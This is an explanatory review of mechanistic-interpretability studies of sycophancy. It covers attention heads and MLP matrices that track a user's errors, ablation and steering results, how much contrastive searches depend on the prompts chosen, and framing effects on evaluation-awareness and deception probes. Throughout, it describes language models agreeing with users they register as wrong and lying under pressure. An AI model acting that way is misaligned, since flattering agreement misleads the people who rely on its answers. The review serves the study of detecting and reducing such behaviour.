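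None of these studies identifies single neurons that encode another person's belief. The finest-grained result is about parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that changing as few as 0.001% of them, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, significantly alters performance on false-belief tasks. These parameters act through positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order. A model without accurate information about word order will do badly on any story in which objects move, so the result shows which parameters the ability depends on, but not where the model stores beliefs.

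## Does a model that agrees still register the error?

When a model agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its activations may not mark the claim as false, or they may mark it as false but later steps still produce agreement. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manav Pandey calls these accounts "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden", and argues that models register the error.

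If a model registers a user's error even while agreeing with it, researchers could use that signal to detect sycophancy, or they could strengthen the signal. If the model does not register the error, training would first have to teach it to recognize when a user is wrong.

### The same heads for wrong users and false statements

Pandey built two contrasts from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In the first, a user says "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" The answer is wrong on one side of each pair and right on the other. In the second, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, again with a false version and a true version. Each contrast has 200 pairs, and no question appears in both, so a head can't rank highly on both just because it responds to the content of a particular question.

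The study scored each attention head by its write norm at the last prompt token and kept the top √N heads, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head.

| Model | Heads | Length of each list | Heads on both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
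| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

Across all twelve models, the share ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Some of this overlap is unrelated to error, since 5 of the 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B still matched when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve correctness.

Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three small models and ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. The top-15 lists for the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

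Chen and colleagues object that these heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion", since only the opinion's correctness changes. This is a good reason not to call them sycophancy heads, but it barely weakens the claim that models register errors, because that claim requires only that some heads respond when a user says something false.

### Why silencing the heads raises sycophancy

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The rise in sycophancy suggests that these heads do not produce it.

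When the claim is wrong, the heads' shared direction in Gemma promotes tokens such as "neither" and "none", and the opposite direction promotes "yep" and "agreed". The heads therefore seem to push the model towards contradicting the user.

Suppose the user's opinion adds 3 logits in favour of agreeing, and the heads subtract 4 because the claim is false. The margin is −1, and the model corrects the user. With the heads silenced, the margin is +3 and the model agrees. On another question, the heads might subtract only 2, leaving a margin of +1. The intact model would then agree even though the heads responded to the error, so the error would be "registered but overridden".

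The shared heads might instead simply help the model write a negative answer, in which case silencing them would raise agreement without removing any judgement about truth. Gemma-2-2B corrects most wrong users, so contrasting wrong users with right ones also largely contrasts "no" answers with "yes" answers. The true-or-false task has the same problem.

Two results count against this. First, a model that had lost the ability to answer "False" should have fallen towards 50% on the true-or-false test, but Gemma didn't. Second, Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user in Pandey's held-out test, yet a probe trained to separate wrong from right users in that model also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is the study's best evidence that a model can carry the signal while agreeing. But Qwen3-8B's own true-or-false answers were right only 50% of the time, so it made little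 use of the signal there either.

Qwen3-8B is also an exception to the pattern for silencing, which lowered its sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The table shows the change in answer margin (in logits) after silencing in six models. Positive numbers mean more agreement. The random heads have output weights of the same size as those of the shared heads.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Random heads silenced |
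|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads clearly restrain agreement in Gemma, Mixtral and Llama-3.3-70B. In Mistral they have barely more effect than random heads, and in Qwen3-8B they promote agreement. Pandey's summary that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge" fits Gemma-2-2B better than it fits the whole set of models.

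### Weaker evidence at 70 billion parameters

The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is weaker in the largest models tested. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17. In Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy rose by 3 points.

Pandey explains the Llama-3.3 result by its low starting sycophancy rate of 3.5%, which supposedly left little room for change. But the prediction was that sycophancy would rise, and it could have risen by more than 96 points. For Llama-3.1, the explanation is that other heads take over when the ablated ones are missing. That is plausible in a model with 5,120 heads, but ablating heads that didn't matter would give the same null result. Ablating progressively larger sets would help distinguish these two explanations.

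Setting the heads' outputs to zero had a large effect in Llama-3.3-70B, as the table shows, but replacing them with their averages did not. Averaging keeps the part of a head's output that is the same on every prompt, which zeroing removes. The model may therefore depend more on this constant output than on how the heads respond to a false claim. Similarly, Yavuz's capital-city neurons had to be active but did not encode a particular capital.

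The evidence that the shared heads are sufficient is also modest. Copying their activations from runs with a correct user restored about 13% of the difference in both Llama models. Random heads restored much less, but Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu required 85% for a circuit to count as faithful.

Removing the whole wrong-minus-right direction from the residual stream had a larger effect, raising sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, whose shared heads had largely persisted through retraining. In Gemma-2-27B, sycophancy rose from 10.5% to 100%. So the large models seem to use the direction, but the listed heads are probably only some of the components that write it.

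### The same heads write something else for opinions

For a third contrast, Pandey compared agreeing and disagreeing with claims with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, the number of heads on all three top lists was between 51 and 1,755 times the number expected by chance. These multiples are large because three random lists would almost never share a head. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was 4 heads out of 15, which is 51 times chance.

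The heads produced different outputs in the two settings. The opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in absolute value. By comparison, the same heads' outputs for wrong users and for false statements had average cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model.

A head can do this because its output is a vector. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) when the user is wrong about a fact, and by (0, 3) when the model agrees with an opinion. Both changes have a write norm of 3, which puts the head on both lists, but their cosine similarity is 0.

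Heads that respond to opinions also don't necessarily control agreement with them. Silencing the heads common to all three lists lowered opinion agreement by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B but raised it slightly in Gemma-2-2B. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found nearly the same direction for fact and opinion in Gemma-3-12B, so the two aren't perpendicular in every model.

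Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found only limited overlap between sycophancy and truth directions. Both of these earlier studies compared directions, and two tasks can share heads without sharing a direction, which helps to explain why the studies found little overlap.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Pandey also found directions that partly align. Probes trained on wrong and right users reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on false and true statements in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey suggests that the earlier probes had learned details of their training task. But the probes trained on wrong and right users also used the full residual stream, so the difference in method can't explain their success. The prompts are a likelier cause, because a user who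 only asks "are you sure?" makes no false claim for the heads to respond to.

### Whether the right answer survives

Wang and colleagues looked for the right answer instead of a reaction to the wrong one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to the residual stream after each layer, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. At each layer they scored every option x as

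decision score = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

where the highest and lowest are taken over the four options. If the logits for A to D are 1, 3, 5 and 2, option B scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Their scores began to diverge around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer scored higher unless the prompt stated the user's opinion, in which case the user's answer did. Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but they also report that under a stated opinion the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". By that description, the opinion prevents the preference from forming rather than reversing an existing one.

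They also copied activations between the two conditions, which lowered sycophancy by 36% in one direction and produced it in the other. In Llama they did this at layer 32, the last one, where the activations already hold a nearly finished answer. The test therefore provides little evidence of where the change began.

Chen and colleagues examined an earlier stage of the process in the same model. They copied the last token's residual stream from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it. This began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no preference until layer 17. The opinion had therefore reached the last token before the model retrieved any answer, which is consistent with the model never forming a preference for the right one.

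In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) go further and argue that the model erases the right answer. They gave models medical exam questions followed by a hint that a physician favoured a wrong option. A probe trained on runs without hints read the correct letter with over 90% accuracy. On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probe's accuracy fell to about 5% after a late layer, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

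An accuracy of 5% means that the probe was now reading the hinted letter instead of the correct one. The correct answer could still be present in another form, but testing for that would require a probe trained on runs with hints. An example from Joswin and colleagues suggests that the model can retain the underlying facts. When asked to reason about a diabetic patient, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, then chose the hinted option, which listed it as high.

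Pandey also used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, how much more strongly the model favoured the right response when it corrected the user than when it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B this gap peaked at 20.1 logits in layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the final layer. Pandey interprets the peak as a correct judgement that later layers override.

A gap between two groups can't establish that the model reversed itself. If the model favoured the right response by 25 logits when it went on to correct the user and by 5 when it went on to agree, the gap would be 20, and the model would have reversed itself in the second group. But the gap would also be 20 if it favoured the right response by 10 logits before correcting the user and the sycophantic response by 10 before agreeing. In that case, it already leaned towards the user on the questions where it gave in. The average for the sycophantic questions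 alone would distinguish the two cases. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no earlier peak.

These studies all found that a user's opinion changes the computation before the final layer, and that undoing the change can restore the right answer. They disagree over whether the model retains the truth, perhaps partly because they looked for different things. Pandey's signal concerns whether the user's claim is false, while Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Joswin and colleagues looked for the correct answer itself. A model could register that Sydney is not Australia's capital without retrieving Canberra. The prompts encourage this difference, because a model can answer "Am I correct?" just by judging the claim but has to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question.

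### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, places the source of sycophancy in the MLPs instead. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along a direction v and produces an output along a direction u, scaled by the singular value σ. The dominant part or parts have the largest singular values. If σ₁ is 10 and an input extends 0.5 units along v₁, the output extends 5 units along u₁, and halving σ₁ halves that output.

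In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the dominant parts of a single MLP matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening them raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The edit failed in the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour was spread over many parts of the matrix, as Noël had predicted from the weights.

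The method selects its target layer from the weights alone, without a contrast set. This avoids the confounds of wording and length, but the search is not specific to sycophancy. A matrix's dominant parts affect how the model processes a wide range of inputs, so weakening them could change much besides sycophancy. The companion paper, Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that strong compression does impair the models' other abilities, although one edit to Gemma-4-E2B both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

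The attention heads can still be relevant when a single matrix matters this much, because an MLP could amplify the opinion they pass along. The matrix's effect also need not come from a few neurons, because each of its parts can combine thousands of hidden units.

Pandey's tests on Qwen2.5-72B suggest that several MLPs are involved in larger models. Switching off the MLP in layer 78 moved the margin 4.7 logits towards agreement, and switching off the one in layer 70 moved it 1.7 logits the other way. The size of these effects was not clearly related to how much each MLP changed the shared heads' output, so some of the influence must bypass those heads. Qwen2.5-72B is five times the size of the largest model Noël tested, so the two results don't contradict each other.

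Noël interprets the single matrix as a place where truthfulness and compliance compete. The edits show that the matrix affects compliance, but not that a signal for the truth is present while the model agrees. They are therefore also compatible with blind agreement.

### What "registers" can mean

In a weak sense, a model registers an error if its activations differ depending on whether the user is wrong or right. There is strong evidence that this happens, and fairly strong evidence that in some models the difference pushes against agreement. Whether the model knows that the user is wrong is a separate question. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about "phenomenal knowing or intent", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

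The signal also doesn't meet the criteria researchers would set for a belief. The prompts contain no negated statements, so a head that only detects whether an answer fits its question would pass every test.

A model may also agree with a wrong user because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error, which is a further problem for the claim that models recognize errors and agree anyway. Gemma-2-2B misjudged 31% of plain true-or-false statements and agreed with the user in 28% of cases where the user was wrong. Many of those cases may therefore involve questions the model would have gotten wrong on its own. The signal is averaged over all questions, so it could come mostly from the 72% of cases where the model corrected the user.

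A better comparison uses only facts the model knows and only replies that agree with the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues made nearly this comparison and found that the directions for agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right one separated clearly in the middle layers. This is more direct evidence than shared heads that the model registers the error, though it doesn't show that the model uses the difference.

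A third possibility is that the model treats the user's claim as evidence and revises its answer. It would then register the conflict and agree because its judgement had changed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this on four frontier models, using questions they had answered correctly. Their deference barely changed when they were told that a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

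This is evidence against the idea that the model agrees only to please whoever is reading. The model could still register the error and agree anyway, because it may have learned in training to agree whether or not the user is reading.

In the same study, researchers selected 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using only examples of sycophancy, then set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A separate search using only claims from reliable sources selected about a third of the same weights.

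The behaviour of the frontier models also suggests this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%, even though the suggestion was correct on half of the questions.

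## How the choice of example prompts changes the result

Researchers usually run a contrastive search on only one sample of prompts. A search on another sample from the same source, worded the same way, might find different neurons. If so, the neurons found depend on the sample as well as the model.

### Comparing two results

Two searches can agree on which components they select, or on the direction those components form together. Suppose two searches each select two features, and each feature writes a fixed vector:

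| Feature | Vector | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | selected | selected |
| B | (4, −3) | selected | – |
| C | (3, −4) | – | selected |
| Average of selected features | | (4, 0) | (3.5, −0.5) |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, here 1/3. Two lists of 30 that share 10 items would score 0.20. The cosine similarity of the two averages u and v is

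cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = 14 / (4 × 3.54) = 0.99

So the lists differ while the averages almost coincide, because B and C point in similar directions.

### Swapping only the negative side

Saadatinia and colleagues tested how much their method, CircuitSteer, depends on the negative prompts. The method looks for edges, which in this case are pairs of SAE features from successive studied layers that are active on the same prompts and point in at least slightly similar directions. It scores each edge by

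score = share of positive prompts where the edge is active − share of negative prompts where it is active

and keeps the top 30. The researchers kept the positive prompts for Gemma-2-2B fixed, replaced the negative ones, and compared each result with the original. They did this for sycophancy and for toxicity. "Effect" is how far steering lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, or the toxicity score.

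| Behaviour | Negative prompts | Edge overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | Fresh draw, same domain | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | Fresh draw, same domain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
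| Toxicity | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |

Unrelated text ruined the search for sycophancy but not for toxicity. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, and Wikipedia articles are not. In this invented example, one edge responds to lettered options and another to agreement with the user:

| Edge | Active on sycophancy prompts | Active on other multiple-choice prompts | Active on Wikipedia | Score against multiple-choice | Score against Wikipedia |
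|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 95% | 90% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Agreement | 40% | 10% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Comparing the sycophancy prompts with other multiple-choice questions ranks the agreement edge first, while comparing them with Wikipedia puts the format edge first. The list has only 30 places, so in the Wikipedia comparison, edges for options, questions and biographies can leave no room for others. The toxicity prompts are ordinary web text, so toxicity is still a large part of what distinguishes them from Wikipedia.

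Example prompts that share a format can still give different results. Redrawing the examples from the same domain cut the effect on sycophancy by 80%, to below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues elsewhere treat as noise. That result is hard to reconcile with their description of the search as robust to redrawing the examples.

### Redrawing both sides

They base their claim of robustness on a separate test, in which they redrew both sides from fixed pools using two random seeds. For sycophancy, the two draws had an edge overlap of 0.58, or 22 shared edges for lists of 30. The steering vectors from the two draws had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the effect averaged 0.073 and barely differed between draws.

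The vectors agree better than the edges because CircuitSteer averages, at each layer, the directions of all features that belong to a retained edge. Replacing one feature changes only one term of the average, and changes that term little if the new feature points in a similar direction, as with B and C. The average also doesn't depend on how the features are paired, so the same features joined by different edges give the same vector.

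These figures probably overstate how closely the search's results would agree on new prompts. The redrawn samples had an average edge overlap of only 0.22 and a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the original sample. They may resemble each other more than they resemble the original because two draws from the same pool can have many prompts in common. Two seeds also give only one comparison, which is too few to show how much the results normally vary.

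Edge overlap did not reliably predict whether steering worked. The redrawn samples and the fresh negative draw had nearly the same overlap with the original, 0.22 and 0.20, but their steering effects were 0.073 and 0.014. The cosine similarities, 0.77 and 0.45, matched the effects better.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. Within a model, overlap was almost uncorrelated with how well a circuit found under one condition worked under another. Yavuz also found groups with no neuron in common that could each change an answer. A different list is therefore weak evidence that the model is using a different mechanism. But running the search only once doesn't show which members of the list would appear again.

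### Why small changes in score change the list

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Each component has an average effect over all the prompts a researcher might have used, and the sample gives a noisy estimate of that average. A cut-off on these estimates determines which components are included, so a tiny change in a component's score can add or remove it.

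Some of this noise comes from the behaviour of the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the effects varied widely between prompts. They also reran the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original set of prompts and drawn from it with repeats allowed. They recommend bootstrapping as routine practice. In a neuron search, a researcher could use it to report how often each neuron was selected.

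A short calculation shows how large the noise can be. With n independent prompts on each side and a spread of s within each side, the standard error of a neuron's activation difference is

standard error = s√(2/n)

Suppose a neuron's true mean activation differs between the two sets of prompts by half a standard deviation. With eight prompts per set, the 95% range for the estimated difference runs from about −0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, so even the sign is uncertain. With 100 prompts per set it runs from 0.22 to 0.78, and with 1,000 from 0.41 to 0.59. Even with 1,000, a different sample of prompts can change which neurons near the cut-off are selected.

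The scoring method can also add noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. The usual method, based on integrated gradients, moves the input from one prompt to the other in small steps, then multiplies a component's total change in activation by its average gradient. The paper's version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step.

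Suppose a component's activation rises by 3 while its gradient is 2, then by 1 while its gradient is 0. The usual method multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. The new method multiplies each change by its own gradient, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, the actual effect in this example. On grammar and other simple tasks in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new scores gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as the old ones. Some of the apparent dependence on the prompts is therefore error in the score. Contrastive neuron attribution avoids this error because it uses no gradients, but sampling noise can still affect its results.

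### How many examples are enough

Studies differ greatly in how many examples they use. Herring and colleagues used eight prompts on each side of the contrast for some tasks and 100 for their main refusal test, "to ensure statistical stability". Many searches for sycophancy used hundreds or thousands of pairs.

Braun measured how quickly a steering vector stabilises as the number of example pairs grows. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun compared a vector made from 500 pairs with vectors made from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Agreement with a vector made from entirely new pairs would be somewhat lower, because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs they were compared against.

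How much lower can be estimated roughly. Let μ be the true mean difference and V the total variance of the individual differences around it. Averaging n pairs adds an error with a squared length of about V/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is usually almost perpendicular to μ, so

cosine with the true direction ≈ 1 / √(1 + V/(n‖μ‖²))

If V is 30 times ‖μ‖², the vector from a subset of 100 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with Braun's 500-pair reference. Most of the behaviours had a higher similarity, so the following figures describe a fairly difficult behaviour.

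| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two separate samples | Length relative to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 450 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

For such a behaviour, two researchers who each used eight prompt pairs would get vectors that point in quite different directions. Both vectors would also be about twice as long as the true one, because the error in each estimate adds to its length.

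Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. As they added examples, the difference between the positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved. In the case they plotted, a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets kept improving as the strength increased. A vector that is mostly error disturbs the model more for the same change in behaviour, which would explain this.

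The number of examples can also be misleading. Bas and Novak had 200 examples per behaviour, but they made them by combining ten prompts, five for each side of the contrast, with 20 questions. Each prompt therefore appeared in a fifth of the examples on its side, and adding more questions would not have reduced the effect of its quirks.

Braun found that directions settled more slowly, as example pairs were added, for behaviours that were harder to steer. Sycophancy was the hardest of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues steered in Llama 2 13B, so 100 pairs may be too few for it. But Bas and Novak found that sycophancy was among the behaviours where steering gave the largest improvement over prompting, so the number of pairs needed probably depends on the model and the type of contrast.

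Small sets of prompts can also miss parts of a behaviour. Of the eight harmful prompts that Herring and colleagues list, five concern access to accounts or false and stolen identities, one concerns explosives, and none involves hate speech or self-harm. The method would therefore be unlikely to find neurons that matter only for refusing requests of those last two kinds.

Even so, a small set of prompts can produce a useful list of neurons. Herring and colleagues report two refusal experiments on the same eight chat models, one using fewer prompts to find the neurons. In five of the eight, modifying the neurons found with the smaller set cut refusals by a larger share. But the unmodified models also refused at different rates in the two experiments. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, refused 43% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The researchers attribute this difference to the size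 of the prompt set, which can't affect an unmodified model. Something else must have changed, so the experiments aren't a fair test of set size.

More direct evidence comes from an image model. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found in repeated searches overlapped steadily more as the number of images increased. A similar test for sycophancy neurons would repeat the search at several sample sizes and look for the size at which the list of neurons stops changing.

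### Directions from two sycophancy datasets

Yang and colleagues compared directions from two sycophancy datasets. They built one direction from 450 of the Perez questions and the other from 300 items in the set that Panickssery and colleagues had used, with no items in common. Across the base and final versions of three models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.89 to 0.96, compared with less than 0.03 in absolute value for random directions. For a behaviour like the one in the table above, directions from samples of 450 and 300 items would have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 even if both samples came from a single dataset, so sampling noise alone might explain why the similarity was below 1.

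This is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on particular questions, but weaker evidence that it represents sycophancy. Both datasets use the same format, so any side effect of that format would appear in the direction from each dataset.

Yang and colleagues found signs of such a side effect when they steered SmolLM3 3B. Of their 300 test questions, 200 offered "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", and "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer to half of those. Strongly adding the direction pushed the model towards A by 3.5 logits on average. When they swapped the order of the options, the same steering pushed the model towards B by 1.4 logits, so the push was partly towards the word "Agree". As a result, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65 when they added the direction, and to 0.57 when they subtracted it.

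In free-text answers, adding the direction at the same strength raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score by 26.5 points out of 100, while random directions raised it by an average of 4 points. But every prompt in that test ended by asking the model to agree with something dubious, so a general tendency to say yes would also have raised the score. A stricter check would compare these directions with one derived from factual questions, with the user being right in half of them.

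## How wording and instructions change the result

Researchers can also keep each question the same and change only the words around it. A user who believes the capital of Australia is Sydney might write "I think it's Sydney", "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" or "My teacher says it's Sydney". Many searches use just one wording, and another might have produced a different direction or list of neurons.

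### Thirty-six framings of one contrast

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) contains the most thorough test of wording, though it studied evaluation awareness (whether a model's activations differ when it is being tested) rather than sycophancy or belief. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by taking the mean activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use.

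Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. One evaluation framing describes a trial watched by human supervisors, and others mention a benchmark or a certification. The deployment framings include a private chat, a production service and an agent partway through a job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs. The task text is the same in all of them, so any difference between their directions must come from the framing.

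Two directions built from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. Reading only the last token instead of averaging over the prompt gave nearly the same similarity between pairs, 0.35.

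Noël also split the variance of the directions. About 27% was common to all framings, 40% depended on the evaluation framing and 32% on the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for two directions with the same evaluation framing, 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 for two that share neither. Averaging over all pairs in the design gives the reported 0.37. Two research groups that each write their own prompts would usually share neither framing, so 0.27 is a better estimate than 0.37 of how well their directions would agree.

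### Why more questions don't help

Noël next scored how well each direction distinguished test prompts from ordinary requests in a separate set of 400. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so an AUROC of 0.7 scores 0.2. Here are the scores for four Qwen2.5 models when the supervised-trial framing is contrasted with three different deployment framings.

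| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The largest model ranks first in the top row and last in the second row. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had conflicting results on whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range.

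Four models are very few for a correlation, but each framing produces its own fairly stable trend. When Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test items, the results from the two halves correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples.

Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between models. Much more came from models responding differently to different framings. Noël's formula for how reliably the scores rank models is

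reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, F the variance from models responding differently to framings, I the same for test items, and R the remainder. The design has k framings and n blocks of items.

If M is set to 1, the published figures imply that F is about 46 and I about 3.4. With one framing and unlimited items, the reliability is 1/(1 + 46), or 0.02. With unlimited framings and Noël's four blocks of items, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. More items would make each number in the table more precise, but the models would still rank differently from row to row. Averaging over framings reduces that variation.

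Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, takes about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as Noël measured, no number of framings would be enough without more items.

The 0.8% is a rough figure because it comes from four models in one family. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in the Qwen3 family and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more variance than the model did.

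### What carries over to sycophancy and belief

Researchers build directions for sycophancy and truth with the same subtraction, so the same problem could arise. Its severity should depend on whether the two sides of the contrast are worded differently.

In a completion contrast, both completions follow the same user biography, so the biography cancels. This may be why Yang and colleagues got nearly the same direction from two datasets whose biographies differ in style. Their result is the best reason not to apply the 0.37 figure to every sycophancy vector.

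An instruction contrast has no such protection from wording effects, because it measures the effect of changing the instruction's wording. Persona vectors use this kind of contrast, which makes them the closest match to Noël's design. A condition contrast falls in between. The average covers many wordings of a user's belief if each question has its own biography, but the result may depend heavily on one phrase if every question gets the same "I think it's…".

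Noël's framings also describe different situations, and a model could reasonably represent a supervised trial differently from a leaderboard. Changing only the wording, such as replacing "I think" with "I believe", would probably change a direction much less.

The closest evidence on honesty comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes to tell whether a model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The model's reply was the same factual statement either way. They left out its last five tokens so the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

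Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%. On one test, in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew, probes trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. Probes trained with instructions about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.70, but the researchers picked that pair of instructions after seeing the results.

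These shares overstate the effect of wording alone, because the instructions also differed in meaning. Thirty-four pairs rephrased honesty and dishonesty in general, and 23 targeted particular behaviours, such as bluffing and concealment. Some quite different instructions also gave nearly the same probe. The scores from six such instructions, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

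Direct evidence on how wording affects sycophantic behaviour is limited. *SyPS* (2026) added a request for independent judgement to prompts, then tested two paraphrases of it, including "Do not just validate my view; give your own honest assessment." On one dataset, the original request changed the score by −0.196, and the paraphrases changed it by −0.182 on average. On another, the changes were −0.042 and −0.029. Paraphrasing the request did not reverse the effect, but it changed the effect's size proportionally more on the second dataset, where the effect was smaller.

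### Asking the model to judge correctness

Wording can also change a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the same statements with and without an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received either a statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France," or the statement with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.

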